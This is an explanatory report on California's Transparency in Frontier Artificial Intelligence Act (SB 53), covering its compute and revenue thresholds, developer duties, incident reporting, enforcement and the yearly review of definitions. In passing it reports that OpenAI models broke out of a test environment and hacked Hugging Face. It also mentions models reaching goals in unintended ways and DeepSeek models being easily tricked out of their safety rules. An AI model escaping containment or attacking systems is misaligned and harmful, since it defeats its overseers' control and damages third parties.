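# California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act: What It Requires and How It Is Enforced

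## What the Act is and who administers it

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (the Act) is a California statute that requires companies building the most compute-intensive artificial intelligence (AI) models to publish how they manage the risk of a catastrophe and to report serious safety incidents to the state. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it as Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. The bill sets no starting date for these duties, so they began on 1 January 2026, the usual date for California statutes enacted in 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) confirms that the law took effect then.

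SB 53 added provisions to three of California's codes. GovBuddy's *SB 53* gives the final text, filed as Chapter 138 of the Statutes of 2025. The longest part is the Act itself, sections 22757.10 to 22757.16 of the Business and Professions Code, which contains the definitions, the developers' duties, the state agencies' tasks and the penalty. Sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code protect employees who report dangers at these companies, using definitions similar but not identical to the Act's. Section 11546.8 of the Government Code creates a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster for AI research and development, once the Legislature appropriates money for it. Under the bill's closing provisions, courts must construe it liberally, and duties and remedies under other laws remain in place.

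### The technical terms

The Act concerns foundation models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that Newsom commissioned, describes these as general-purpose technologies that take a great deal of data and computing to produce and can power many different applications. Under the Act, a foundation model is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. Two examples from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), illustrate the definition. Netflix's recommendation system was trained on narrow data, its users' viewing habits, and has a single purpose, so it would presumably not qualify. The models behind ChatGPT would qualify because they were trained on the written contents of the internet and can perform almost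 any task involving text.

Such a model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called model weights, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. The weights start with more or less arbitrary values. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly run examples through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired one, and adjust each weight slightly to reduce the error. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights and enough hardware can run the model without its developer, which is why several provisions of the Act deal with theft of the weights or tampering with them.

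Each of those steps consists of elementary arithmetic, and the total number of operations is the training compute. The Act defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as a person who has trained one or begun to. A machine that performs a billion billion operations per second would need just over three years to do 10^26 of them, but developers finish much sooner by splitting the work across many thousands of chips. Compute serves as a stand-in for capability because, as the committee explains, progress in AI has come mostly from "scaling", meaning larger resources for training. Bommasani and colleagues estimate that the compute used to train the leading models grows about fourfold per year.

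Training continues after the first long run. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on a smaller, selected set of examples to improve it at certain tasks or change how it responds. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and receives a reward or punishment for the result, and the developer adjusts the weights towards whatever earned the reward. The committee notes that models can reach the goal in ways their developers did not expect, which is part of why people worry about losing control of them. Both methods change the weights, and the Act counts the compute they use towards the threshold.

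Developers usually publish a system card (or model card) with a new model, describing what the model can do, which tests they ran and which safeguards they applied. Bommasani and colleagues quote the April 2025 card for the models o3 and o4-mini, in which OpenAI wrote that several biology tests showed its models "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. These cards were voluntary before 2026. A developer may now put the disclosures that the Act requires in its system card instead of a separate document.

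### Disclosure in place of licensing

The Act regulates by requiring disclosure, and its heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which are frontier developers that, with their affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Each must write a frontier AI framework that sets out its protocols for assessing, managing and mitigating catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The Act lists the subjects a framework must cover but lets the company decide how to address them. The committee read the bill as setting no particular standards and only requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with such risks.

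Section 22757.12 gives the framework legal force by requiring the developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish it. Suppose one company promises in its framework to get an outside test before every release of a dangerous model, and another promises only a review by its own staff. If both release such a model after only an internal review, the first has violated the Act and the second, on this ground at least, has not. The law's strictness therefore depends a good deal on what each developer chooses to write, and a company that makes exact and demanding promises takes on more legal exposure than one that stays vague.

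The Act does not require a developer to get a licence or the state's approval before releasing a model. A frontier developer must publish a transparency report, a short public account of the new model, before or when it deploys the model (makes it available for outsiders to use), but it does not have to wait for anyone to read the report.

The Legislature stated in the bill's findings that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. SB 53 therefore made publication mandatory and set a penalty for violations.

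The approach goes back to September 2024, when Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and broader bill by Wiener. He then asked three experts to lead the study by Bommasani and colleagues. Their report of 17 June 2025 argued for principles "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify'" and took no position on any particular bill. The three leaders later wrote, in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), that the Act "moves us towards" those principles. That wording seems fair, since lawmakers had by then removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

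### What each public body does

*Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (Newsom, 2025) states that the Act would establish "state-level oversight" of advanced AI. The Act grants modest oversight powers and divides them among several bodies.

The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters, receives developers' confidential filings and must review them. These are reports of critical safety incidents (four kinds of event that the Act defines) and large frontier developers' summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Members of the public may also report incidents, and Cal OES may review those reports. It may pass incident reports on to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after weighing the risk to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national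 security. The Act also lets Cal OES accept compliance with a suitable federal reporting rule in place of the state's, but doesn't let it fine a developer or order changes to a model.

Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for company lawyers from early 2026, reported that Cal OES had no official reporting system yet and offered only contact details on its website. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page now links to a secure portal for both kinds of filing. The page belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the agency's unit for digital threats.

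California's Attorney General enforces the Act, and only he can sue for its civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Covered employees, the staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can report to him through an existing whistleblower hotline. Because the Act leaves other remedies intact, he can also sue AI developers under older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta used such laws on 16 November 2026 to sue OpenAI over an attack in July in which its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* gives two grounds for the suit, public nuisance and the Unfair Competition Law, California's general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

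Every year, starting no later than 1 January 2027, the Department of Technology must consider whether the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer still fit the state of the technology, and recommend changes to the Legislature. Any change to the Act's coverage requires a new statute. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General adjust by regulation who falls under the law, but lawmakers removed this power, according to the committee's analysis.

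The Legislature thus keeps control of the Act's scope, and it receives yearly reports from Cal OES and the Attorney General as well as the department's recommendations. It may consider larger changes first. On 18 November 2026 Newsom released the recommendations of a four-person expert panel. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), the panel wants mandatory testing by independent auditors, state standards for safety and security, and state officials to be able to order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous system. Legislators can introduce bills on these proposals from 7 December. If the proposals pass, California will have moved some way from requiring disclosure towards direct supervision.

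### The duties in brief

In the table, "every frontier developer" includes the large ones.

| Who owes it | Duty | To whom | By when | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | Write, follow and publish a frontier AI framework | The public, on its website | Since 1 January 2026; review at least yearly; publish material changes within 30 days | Yes, with permitted redactions |
| Every frontier developer | Publish a transparency report; large developers add summaries of their risk assessments | The public, on its website | Before or at deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes, with permitted redactions |
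| Large frontier developer | Send summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Cal OES | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it gives Cal OES in writing | No |
| Every frontier developer | Report critical safety incidents | Cal OES | Within 15 days of discovery | No |
| Every frontier developer | Disclose an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours of discovery | No specific rule in the Act |
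| Every frontier developer | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk; for large developers, nor about compliance with the framework | Everyone | At all times | Not applicable |
| Every frontier developer | Allow protected reports without retaliation, and give notice of employees' rights | Covered employees | At all times; notice by permanent posting or yearly in writing | No |
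| Large frontier developer | Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | Covered employees | At all times, with monthly updates to the person who reported | No |
| Cal OES | Report on critical safety incidents | Legislature and Governor | Yearly from 1 January 2027 | Anonymised totals; no confidentiality rule |
| Attorney General | Report on covered employees' disclosures | Legislature and Governor | Yearly from 1 January 2027 | Anonymised totals; no confidentiality rule |
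| Department of Technology | Recommend updates to the coverage definitions | Legislature | Yearly, the first by 1 January 2027 | No confidentiality rule |

Summaries of the Act get some of these entries wrong. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists the internal reporting channel as a duty of all frontier developers, but section 1107.1 of the Labor Code requires it only of large ones. The alert's opening list also limits the 24-hour deadline to incidents that involve death or serious injury. Under the statute, an imminent risk of either is enough, so the deadline can apply before anyone is harmed. The committee's synopsis counts the 15 days from the incident, but the statute counts them from its discovery, which can be months later.

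## Which models and developers the Act covers

Three definitions in section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code determine who has duties under the Act: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. Each builds on the one before. Revenue alone does not bring a company under the Act, so a company with $50 billion in sales that has only ever trained smaller models has no duties under it.

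People in the field use "frontier model" more loosely than the Act does, for any of the best current models. The Assembly committee also uses the term this way, citing as examples OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.0, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025), DeepSeek's latest models were below the Act's threshold in October 2025, although federal testers had found them far easier to hijack, or to trick into ignoring their safety rules, than similar American models.

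### The compute test

The Act's compute threshold applies only to foundation models, so specialised systems of any size are excluded. In 2022 researchers altered an AI system for designing drugs so that it rewarded toxicity, and within six hours it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. The committee cites this as an example of the dangers of AI, but the system's purpose was probably too narrow for it to count as a foundation model, in which case the Act would not apply to it.

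A foundation model is a frontier model if the computing power used to train it is "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", according to the statute's text on GovBuddy. Integer operations are arithmetic on whole numbers, and floating-point operations are arithmetic on numbers with a movable decimal point. The threshold applies to the total number of operations, not the number per second. Operations count equally whatever their numerical precision, so a developer cannot lower its total by switching to a less precise number format.

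The compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" to a preceding foundation model. If a developer keeps training one model through several releases, each release's total therefore includes all the earlier training. If it makes two separate versions from the same base, each version's total is the base run plus that version's own extra training.

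Analysts usually estimate training compute with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that the model reads. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more, for a total of about six. The models in this table are hypothetical.

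| Illustration | Calculation | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 billion parameters, all active, 40 trillion tokens | 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) | 9.6 × 10^25 | No, 4% short |
| The same model after reinforcement learning that adds 10% | 9.6 × 10^25 × 1.1 | 1.06 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Sparse model with 49 billion active parameters, 40 trillion tokens | 6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13) | 1.2 × 10^25 | No, about an eighth of the threshold |

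In reinforcement learning, the model must generate many attempts at its tasks before the developer can reward any of them. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so 5 trillion tokens of attempts by the 400-billion-parameter model would take 4 × 10^24 operations, exactly the amount it still needs to reach the threshold. If only the adjustments to the weights counted, the developer might stay below the threshold. But the attempts should count too, because the Act counts computing "for" reinforcement learning without dividing it up.

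The sparse model's estimated training compute is so low because each token passes through only a small part of the model. Its total parameter count could be many times larger than 49 billion without changing the estimate. It would have to be trained on about 340 trillion tokens to reach California's threshold, but it already exceeds the 10^25 operations at which the European Union's AI Act by default treats a model as posing systemic risk.

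### Computing that probably does not count

Running a finished model for its users (inference) is not training, however much computing it takes. *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the resources AI models require, found that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development.

Much of the research half of a company's computing does not count toward the threshold either. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, AI companies run many smaller experiments to find a good training recipe before they commit to a long run. Those experiments train other models, so they are not part of the final model's "original training run". A company's total computing budget is therefore a poor guide to whether any one of its models exceeds the threshold.

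It is less clear whether the total includes the computing used to generate synthetic data, meaning text that one model produces for training another. The Act does not mention synthetic data. A developer would argue that generating the training material comes before the training run. However, the Act's list of what the total "shall include" need not be exhaustive, and courts must construe the law liberally. The developer's reading fits the words better, since every item on the list is a stage of training. The question matters mainly for models close to the threshold, because a 400-billion-parameter model would use about 8 × 10^24 operations to generate 10 trillion tokens.

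In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher". Training a student with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 operations, less than 1% of the threshold. A student that starts from fresh weights is a new model, so its total should not include the teacher's training, even if that took 5 × 10^26 operations. But a developer can also make a small model by cutting parts out of the large one and training what remains. That looks like a modification of a preceding foundation model, so the large model's training would count too. Of two small models with similar ability, one could therefore exceed the threshold and the other not, because their developers made them differently.

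### Who is a frontier developer

The Act defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. A company that begins a training run planned at 2 × 10^26 operations is therefore a frontier developer from the first day of the run. Under the enacted text, a company that plans to train such a model and has the necessary computing power is not covered until training starts. The committee's analysis is inaccurate on this point, because it describes the term as covering anyone who "plans to train" such a model and has access to the necessary computing power.

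From that day the company must respect the rights of covered employees and must not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It is less clear whether the company must report an accident during the training run. The reporting duty covers incidents involving "frontier models", and a frontier model is one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which does not describe a half-trained model. But the definition of a developer refers to starting to train "a frontier model", which suggests that a model has that status from the start of training. Covering models still in training serves the Act's purpose better, because a model can cause harm inside a company before its training ends.

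If a developer abandons a training run at 4 × 10^25 operations, the Act would seem to no longer cover it, because it has not used the required compute and no longer intends to. A developer that completes a run remains covered even after it withdraws the model from sale, because it "has trained" a frontier model. For the same reason, companies that crossed the threshold in 2025 had duties from 1 January 2026 even if they trained nothing new.

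Suppose company A trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and releases the weights, and company B fine-tunes it with 10^23. The new version is a frontier model because its total includes the original run. Company B is probably not a frontier developer, because that definition depends on the computing power "the person has used, or intends to use", and B used a tiny fraction of the threshold. One could argue that B is covered, since the developer definition refers back to the rule that adds the original run to the total. Under that reading, however, a student who fine-tuned A's model on a rented chip would have to report incidents to the state. The Legislature's findings weigh heavily against that result, because they state that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier.

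Under the narrower reading, however, a frontier model could have no frontier developer. This would happen if company A used 6 × 10^25 operations to train a model and B, an unrelated company, used another 6 × 10^25 to improve it. The same might happen with two subsidiaries of one group, because the Act combines affiliates' revenue but has no such rule for compute. A court would probably scrutinize a group that divided its training to escape the law.

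It is also unclear whether Company A remains responsible for B's version. In a letter that the committee reprints, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups asked lawmakers to state that a developer's obligations do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. The enacted text does not say this. But it requires a developer to report incidents pertaining to "its" frontier models, and it is at least doubtful that a heavily altered copy that another company controls is still A's.

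A business that only builds a product on someone else's model has no duties under the Act. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that SB 53 places obligations only on model developers, whereas SB 1047 would also have placed them on computing providers and auditors.

The Act does not exempt developers that publish their models' weights. It defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing the weights makes the model available for all of these, so the developer must publish a transparency report at or before release. Giving the weights to outside testers mainly to evaluate the model does not count as deployment.

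**Foreign developers.** The definitions do not depend on where a developer has its offices or trains its models. A company in Beijing or London that passes 10^26 operations fits the definition as well as one in San Francisco. The definition of "deploy" does not include the words "in California", although Singer and Phillips-Robins use them when they describe the transparency report as due when a company releases a model there. But to enforce the Act against a foreign company, the Attorney General would need a California court with authority over the company and some way to collect a penalty.

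The Act does not exempt universities, but in practice it does not reach them, because, as the committee observes, they lack the computing power to do research at the scale of large developers. A big university that did work at that scale could fall in the upper tier, because the revenue test makes no exception for tuition or hospital income. A public university could argue that "person", which the Act does not define, does not include an arm of the state.

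### The $500 million test

A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Gross revenue is money taken in before costs, so a company that loses billions can still be large. Investment does not count as revenue, so a start-up that has raised $2 billion and trained a frontier model but sold nothing is not large unless its affiliates' revenues exceed the threshold.

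An affiliate is a person that controls the developer, is under its control, or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through intermediaries. A lab with $20 million in sales is therefore large if its parent company sells $10 billion worth of cars, or if the investor that controls the lab also controls a retailer with sales that high. The Act does not define control. Full ownership clearly qualifies, but a technology company with a 20% stake and no say over the board would probably not be an affiliate, even if it funded the training.

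A developer's tier depends on its revenue in the previous calendar year. A lab that earned $300 million in 2025 and passes $500 million in August 2026 therefore stays in the lower tier until 1 January 2027, when it becomes a large frontier developer. The Act allows no grace period for writing a framework. *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), a client note from the law firm Latham & Watkins, sensibly advises companies nearing the thresholds to prepare well in advance.

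A takeover can also make a lab a large developer. If a company with $5 billion in 2025 revenue buys a lab in July 2026, the lab probably becomes large on the day the deal closes. The Act does not state whether a company must have been an affiliate during the year it earned the revenue, but the natural reading is that the previous year's revenue of all current affiliates counts.

Most of the Act's requirements apply only to large frontier developers. In addition to the duties of every frontier developer, they must publish a framework, provide summaries of their risk assessments and maintain an anonymous reporting channel.

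Some well-informed summaries confuse the duties of all frontier developers with those of large ones. Singer and Phillips-Robins describe incident reporting as a duty of large developers, but section 22757.13 imposes it on all frontier developers. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists risk assessments as a required part of every frontier developer's transparency report, but the Act requires only large frontier developers to include them. The Act's civil penalty also applies only to large frontier developers.

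Amendments in September 2025 raised the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Trade groups objected to any test of company size, arguing that small companies can build dangerous models too. Bommasani and colleagues had also warned, in their study for Newsom, that such tests may miss small but influential developers and catch established companies that are only trying out AI. The committee's analysis includes the trade groups' objection and quotes the study's warning.

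The warning applies less to a revenue test that comes after a compute test, because a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is doing more than trying out AI. The Act also covers small developers of such models, although the trade groups' letter described the bill as covering these models only if their makers have at least $500 million in revenue. The Act requires much less of small developers, so a small lab can release a very dangerous model without publishing a risk assessment.

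### Companies and models over the line

California has no public list of frontier developers, so the best evidence comes from outside estimates of training compute. Epoch AI found that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model in its data to exceed 10^26 operations. In October 2025, Singer and Phillips-Robins reported that analysts placed only a few models above that threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major labs to follow soon.

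| Developer and model | Estimated operations | Above 10^26? | Source and reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 4 | About 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Epoch AI; largest known run as of July 2026 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | More than 10^26 | Yes | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI, recent models as of October 2025 | More than 10^26 | Yes | Singer and Phillips-Robins, citing outside analysts |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26; probable range 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | Uncertain | Epoch AI; "speculative" |
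| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 × 10^25 | Probably not | Epoch AI; "speculative" |
| Google, Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 5 × 10^25 | Probably not | Epoch AI; "low-precision" |
| ByteDance, Doubao-pro | 2.5 × 10^25 | No | Epoch AI; "high-precision" |
| DeepSeek, latest models as of October 2025 | Less than 10^26 | No | Singer and Phillips-Robins |

One model above the threshold is enough to make its developer a frontier developer, so xAI and OpenAI appear to be covered whatever the size of their newer models. Anthropic's status is less clear from the compute estimates, because the range for Claude Opus 4 runs from half to twice the threshold. Anthropic's letter supporting the bill, which the committee reprints, is better evidence that the company is covered. In it, Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would govern systems built by "frontier AI developers like Anthropic", and it named Google DeepMind, OpenAI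 and Microsoft as other frontier labs.

The Google model in the table dates from 2023, so it is weak evidence of the company's position now. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Google DeepMind probably had the most compute of any AI developers in 2025. At the end of that year, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations per second. If a training run achieves 40% of that, a tenth of OpenAI's chips would reach 10^26 operations in about 17 days. A developer with anywhere near these resources can cross the threshold whenever it chooses, so Google has very likely done so, though this is not proof.

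Estimates for the closed models of 2026 are scarcer. As of July 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still that of Grok 4, released in 2025, although the institute estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a developer should have reached roughly 2.5 × 10^27 operations by then. One may have done so without disclosing it, or the newest models may be smaller than the trend implies. Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, and Transformer reports that the large companies have invested heavily in getting more performance from each operation. A top ranking therefore does not show that a model meets the Act's definition of a frontier model.

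The number of covered models is very likely rising. Epoch AI extrapolated that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 training operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Those totals include only publicly announced models whose compute Epoch AI can estimate.

### Why outsiders cannot easily check

To apply the compute test, an outsider would need the number of active parameters, the number of training tokens and the amount of later training. Developers of closed models rarely publish any of these. Epoch AI estimates the missing figures from hardware details, benchmark scores and comparisons with other models. These estimates are good enough to follow a trend but not to tell whether a model is above or below a fixed threshold.

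A developer can comply fully with the Act without revealing its model's size or training compute. The basic transparency report has seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must add further summaries, but these need not include training compute either.

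Developers also do not have to register or announce that they are covered. Cal OES can get some idea of who is covered from the summaries of internal-use risks it receives, but those filings are exempt from the state's public records law. A published framework does not prove that a company is covered, since several companies published theirs before any law required it. If a company publishes nothing, outsiders cannot tell whether its models are below the threshold or it is breaking the law. The revenue test is also hard for outsiders to apply to private companies, because the public often knows their sales only from press reports.

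The Act requires the Department of Technology, in its yearly review of the definitions, to aim for tests that are "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". Who should fall under the law was still an open question in November 2026, when *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) listed it among the choices California faces in implementing the Act. Until the state adopts a test that others can check, each developer first decides for itself whether the Act covers it, and the Attorney General would probably need the company's internal records to prove that decision was wrong.

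## The yearly review of the coverage definitions

Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code requires the Department of Technology to assess recent evidence and advise the Legislature on any changes that the three coverage definitions need. It must do so by 1 January 2027 and every year after. With this review, the Legislature tries to address a concern Newsom raised when he vetoed SB 1047. He wrote that any effective framework for regulating AI "needs to keep pace with the technology itself", a line the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted in its July 2025 analysis of SB 53.

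The section sets a target for each definition. According to the text on GovBuddy, "frontier model" should apply to foundation models at the frontier of AI development, "frontier developer" to developers who are "themselves at the frontier", and "large frontier developer" to those that are "well-resourced". None of these targets mentions danger. A model two years behind the best ones might still help someone build a weapon, but the department has no clear instruction to bring it under the Act. The Legislature acknowledged this gap in its findings, which state that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

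The department can only recommend changes, and the Legislature does not have to vote on its advice or reply to it. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, is therefore wrong to say that the department "can update this definition". According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, an earlier draft would have let the Attorney General update the definition by regulation from 2027, but he would have had to keep it limited to well-resourced developers at the frontier.

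Changing the definitions by statute is slow because most California bills take effect on 1 January of the year after the governor signs them. Advice delivered on 1 January 2027 would normally not change who has duties until the start of 2028. Legislators can add an urgency clause to make a bill take effect immediately.

### The five considerations

The department must take five matters into account, and the Act does not rank them.

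The department must consider similar thresholds in international standards and in federal law, regulations or guidance on catastrophic risk. The duty is stronger for federal law and regulations, because the department "shall align" with a federal definition to the extent that it is consistent with the Act's purposes. If Congress passed a law on catastrophic AI risk with a threshold of 10^27 operations, the department would have to recommend the same number unless it could explain why that would defeat the Act's purposes. The department does not have to align with the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations, and the list of sources it must consider does not mention the laws of other American states.

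The department must also consider input from academics, industry, the open-source community and governmental entities.

The remaining considerations are how far a person can tell, before starting to train or deploy a model, whether the definitions will apply, how complicated it is to find out, and whether anyone other than the developer can check the answer. The Act directs the department to aim for determinations that can be made earlier, are simpler, and can be verified by outsiders.

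No single test does well on all of these. A capability test might count a model as a frontier model if it can give a novice expert-level help with a biological weapon. This is much closer to the harm the Act is about than a count of operations. But the developer could not apply the test until it had a trained model, and a large company might find out only then that it needed a published framework. A developer can plan around a compute test, but outsiders can rarely check it. Outsiders can run their own capability tests on a model once it is on sale, though not on one that the company uses only internally.

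### The department's consultation

The California Department of Technology collected comments on the three definitions in the first half of 2026. Its web page, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, invited anyone to comment through an online form. The department would review only comments that arrived before 1 June 2026. It also offered information sessions on how to submit them.

The form told people to leave out confidential or proprietary information and warned that the department might publish all responses with the submitters' names. This approach is sensible for most questions but works less well for questions about compute, because companies hold the best evidence and rarely publish it, and the Act gives the department no power to demand it. Unless developers volunteer their figures in some other way, the department will have to rely on the same outside estimates as everyone else.

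It is also unclear whether the department has the staff for this. According to the Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis, the department's existing job is to approve and oversee the state's information technology projects. The Senate floor analysis of SB 53 (2025) lists the bill's expected costs by agency but gives no figure for the yearly review.

The comments do not appear to be public yet, and neither does any draft or report. As of 7 August 2026, the state's register of agency reports showed no filing under *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* (State of California).

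### Is compute the right trigger?

The first argument for a compute threshold is that models trained with more computing tend to be more capable, a finding researchers call scaling laws. A developer must also reserve chips and money before a long training run, so it knows in advance roughly how many operations the run will take. And because training at this scale is expensive, the threshold excludes most small companies without a special exemption. In a letter reprinted in the Senate floor analysis, the bill's sponsors described the companies above 10^26 operations as spending "hundreds of millions or billions of dollars" on training.

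The main objection to a compute threshold is that the relation between compute and capability changes over time. In its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), LawAI supported thresholds but warned that numerical ones are especially likely to become obsolete, partly because of algorithmic efficiency and distillation.

Algorithmic efficiency is the amount of performance a developer gets from each operation. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* puts its historical doubling time at about 16 months. If that pace continued, a developer in early 2030 could match a model trained with 10^26 operations in early 2026 using an eighth of the compute, or 1.25 × 10^25 operations, and the Act would not apply to the new model. Meanwhile, the Assembly committee's analysis cites a projection that implies the largest training runs will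 grow a hundredfold between 2026 and 2030, so the threshold would have to rise to 10^28 to keep its place relative to those runs.

By 2030, then, a threshold that follows the frontier would be 800 times one that follows a fixed level of capability. Both rates are extrapolations and may well be wrong, particularly the growth rate of training runs, since the largest run publicly known in July 2026 was still one from 2025. But as long as efficiency improves and training runs grow, the two thresholds will move apart, and no single compute threshold can follow both. The main disagreement seems to be whether the Act should cover the few most advanced models, which would mean raising the threshold, or every model that could help cause a catastrophe, which would mean lowering it. The section's targets favour the first view.

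Models from 2025 already showed that training compute is an imperfect measure of capability. DeepSeek's models were apparently below the threshold, even though R1 had a reputation as a frontier model. Grok 4 had the largest known training run but was not markedly better than rivals with smaller ones. Singer and Phillips-Robins warn that better algorithms could allow more capable, and riskier, models to stay below the threshold.

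Distillation weakens the link further. Curl argues that a student model can rival its teacher with far less compute, and that the department may need to count the teacher's compute as well. That would close an obvious gap but be hard to administer. A developer that made ten students from one teacher trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would have ten frontier models, and would owe a transparency report for each one it released. A company that learned from a competitor's model might not know how much compute went into it. The department would also need to decide how much imitation is enough to count the teacher's compute, because a developer can pick up another model's answers by accident when it collects text from the web.

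Counting the teacher model's compute would not by itself cover an independent company that distils someone else's model. The definition of frontier developer probably depends only on a company's own computing, so the department would have to recommend changing that definition too.

Reinforcement learning causes a different difficulty. The Act counts it, but it makes the total harder to predict. Suppose a developer plans 8 × 10^25 operations for the first training run and 10^25 for reinforcement learning. The model keeps improving, so the developer extends reinforcement learning to 2.5 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 1.05 × 10^26. It has now become a frontier developer partway through a project that it had planned to keep below the threshold. The total also doesn't depend on what the model learns, so an operation used to reward successful hacking counts the same as one used to reward politeness.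 Developers rarely disclose how much reinforcement learning they do, so it is hard to say how often either problem affects a model's status in practice.

Compute is therefore an acceptable first filter for finding the companies that train very large models, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous a particular model is and will probably become a worse one.

### Raising the number or changing the test

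The simplest recommendation would be to raise the threshold. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents the yearly review as a response to "scope creep", the prospect that more and more developers will cross a fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper and investment grows. A higher threshold would keep the Act focused on the leading developers and would be as easy to apply as the present one.

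Raising the threshold could also leave the law covering few or no developers. Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10^26 operations were the most for any known model as of July 2026, so a threshold of 10^27 would exclude every model with a public estimate. OpenAI or xAI might still be covered because of a larger model whose size they had not disclosed, but outsiders could not tell. Employees at a company that fell below the new threshold would also lose the special protections of SB 53, because the Labor Code uses the Act's definition of frontier developer. On the public evidence, there is little reason to raise the threshold in the first report.

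The department could also recommend adding or replacing a test rather than changing a number. Bommasani and colleagues, whom the sponsors quote in their letter, advised the state to have a way of "revising or replacing metrics if needed". One possibility is to keep the compute test and add a capability test for models below the threshold. A company training a model with more than 10^26 operations would still know its status in advance, and a model below that level would come under the Act only if it showed a listed dangerous capability. This would cover some distilled and unusually efficient models.

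The drawback is that somebody has to test the smaller models. Requiring every developer to do so would burden the companies that the Legislature wanted to spare. A lower compute floor for testing, perhaps the EU's 10^25, would limit that burden, but it would again exclude the most efficient models. The state would also have to choose the tests and passing scores and keep both up to date, because a score that only the best models reach in 2027 might be ordinary by 2029.

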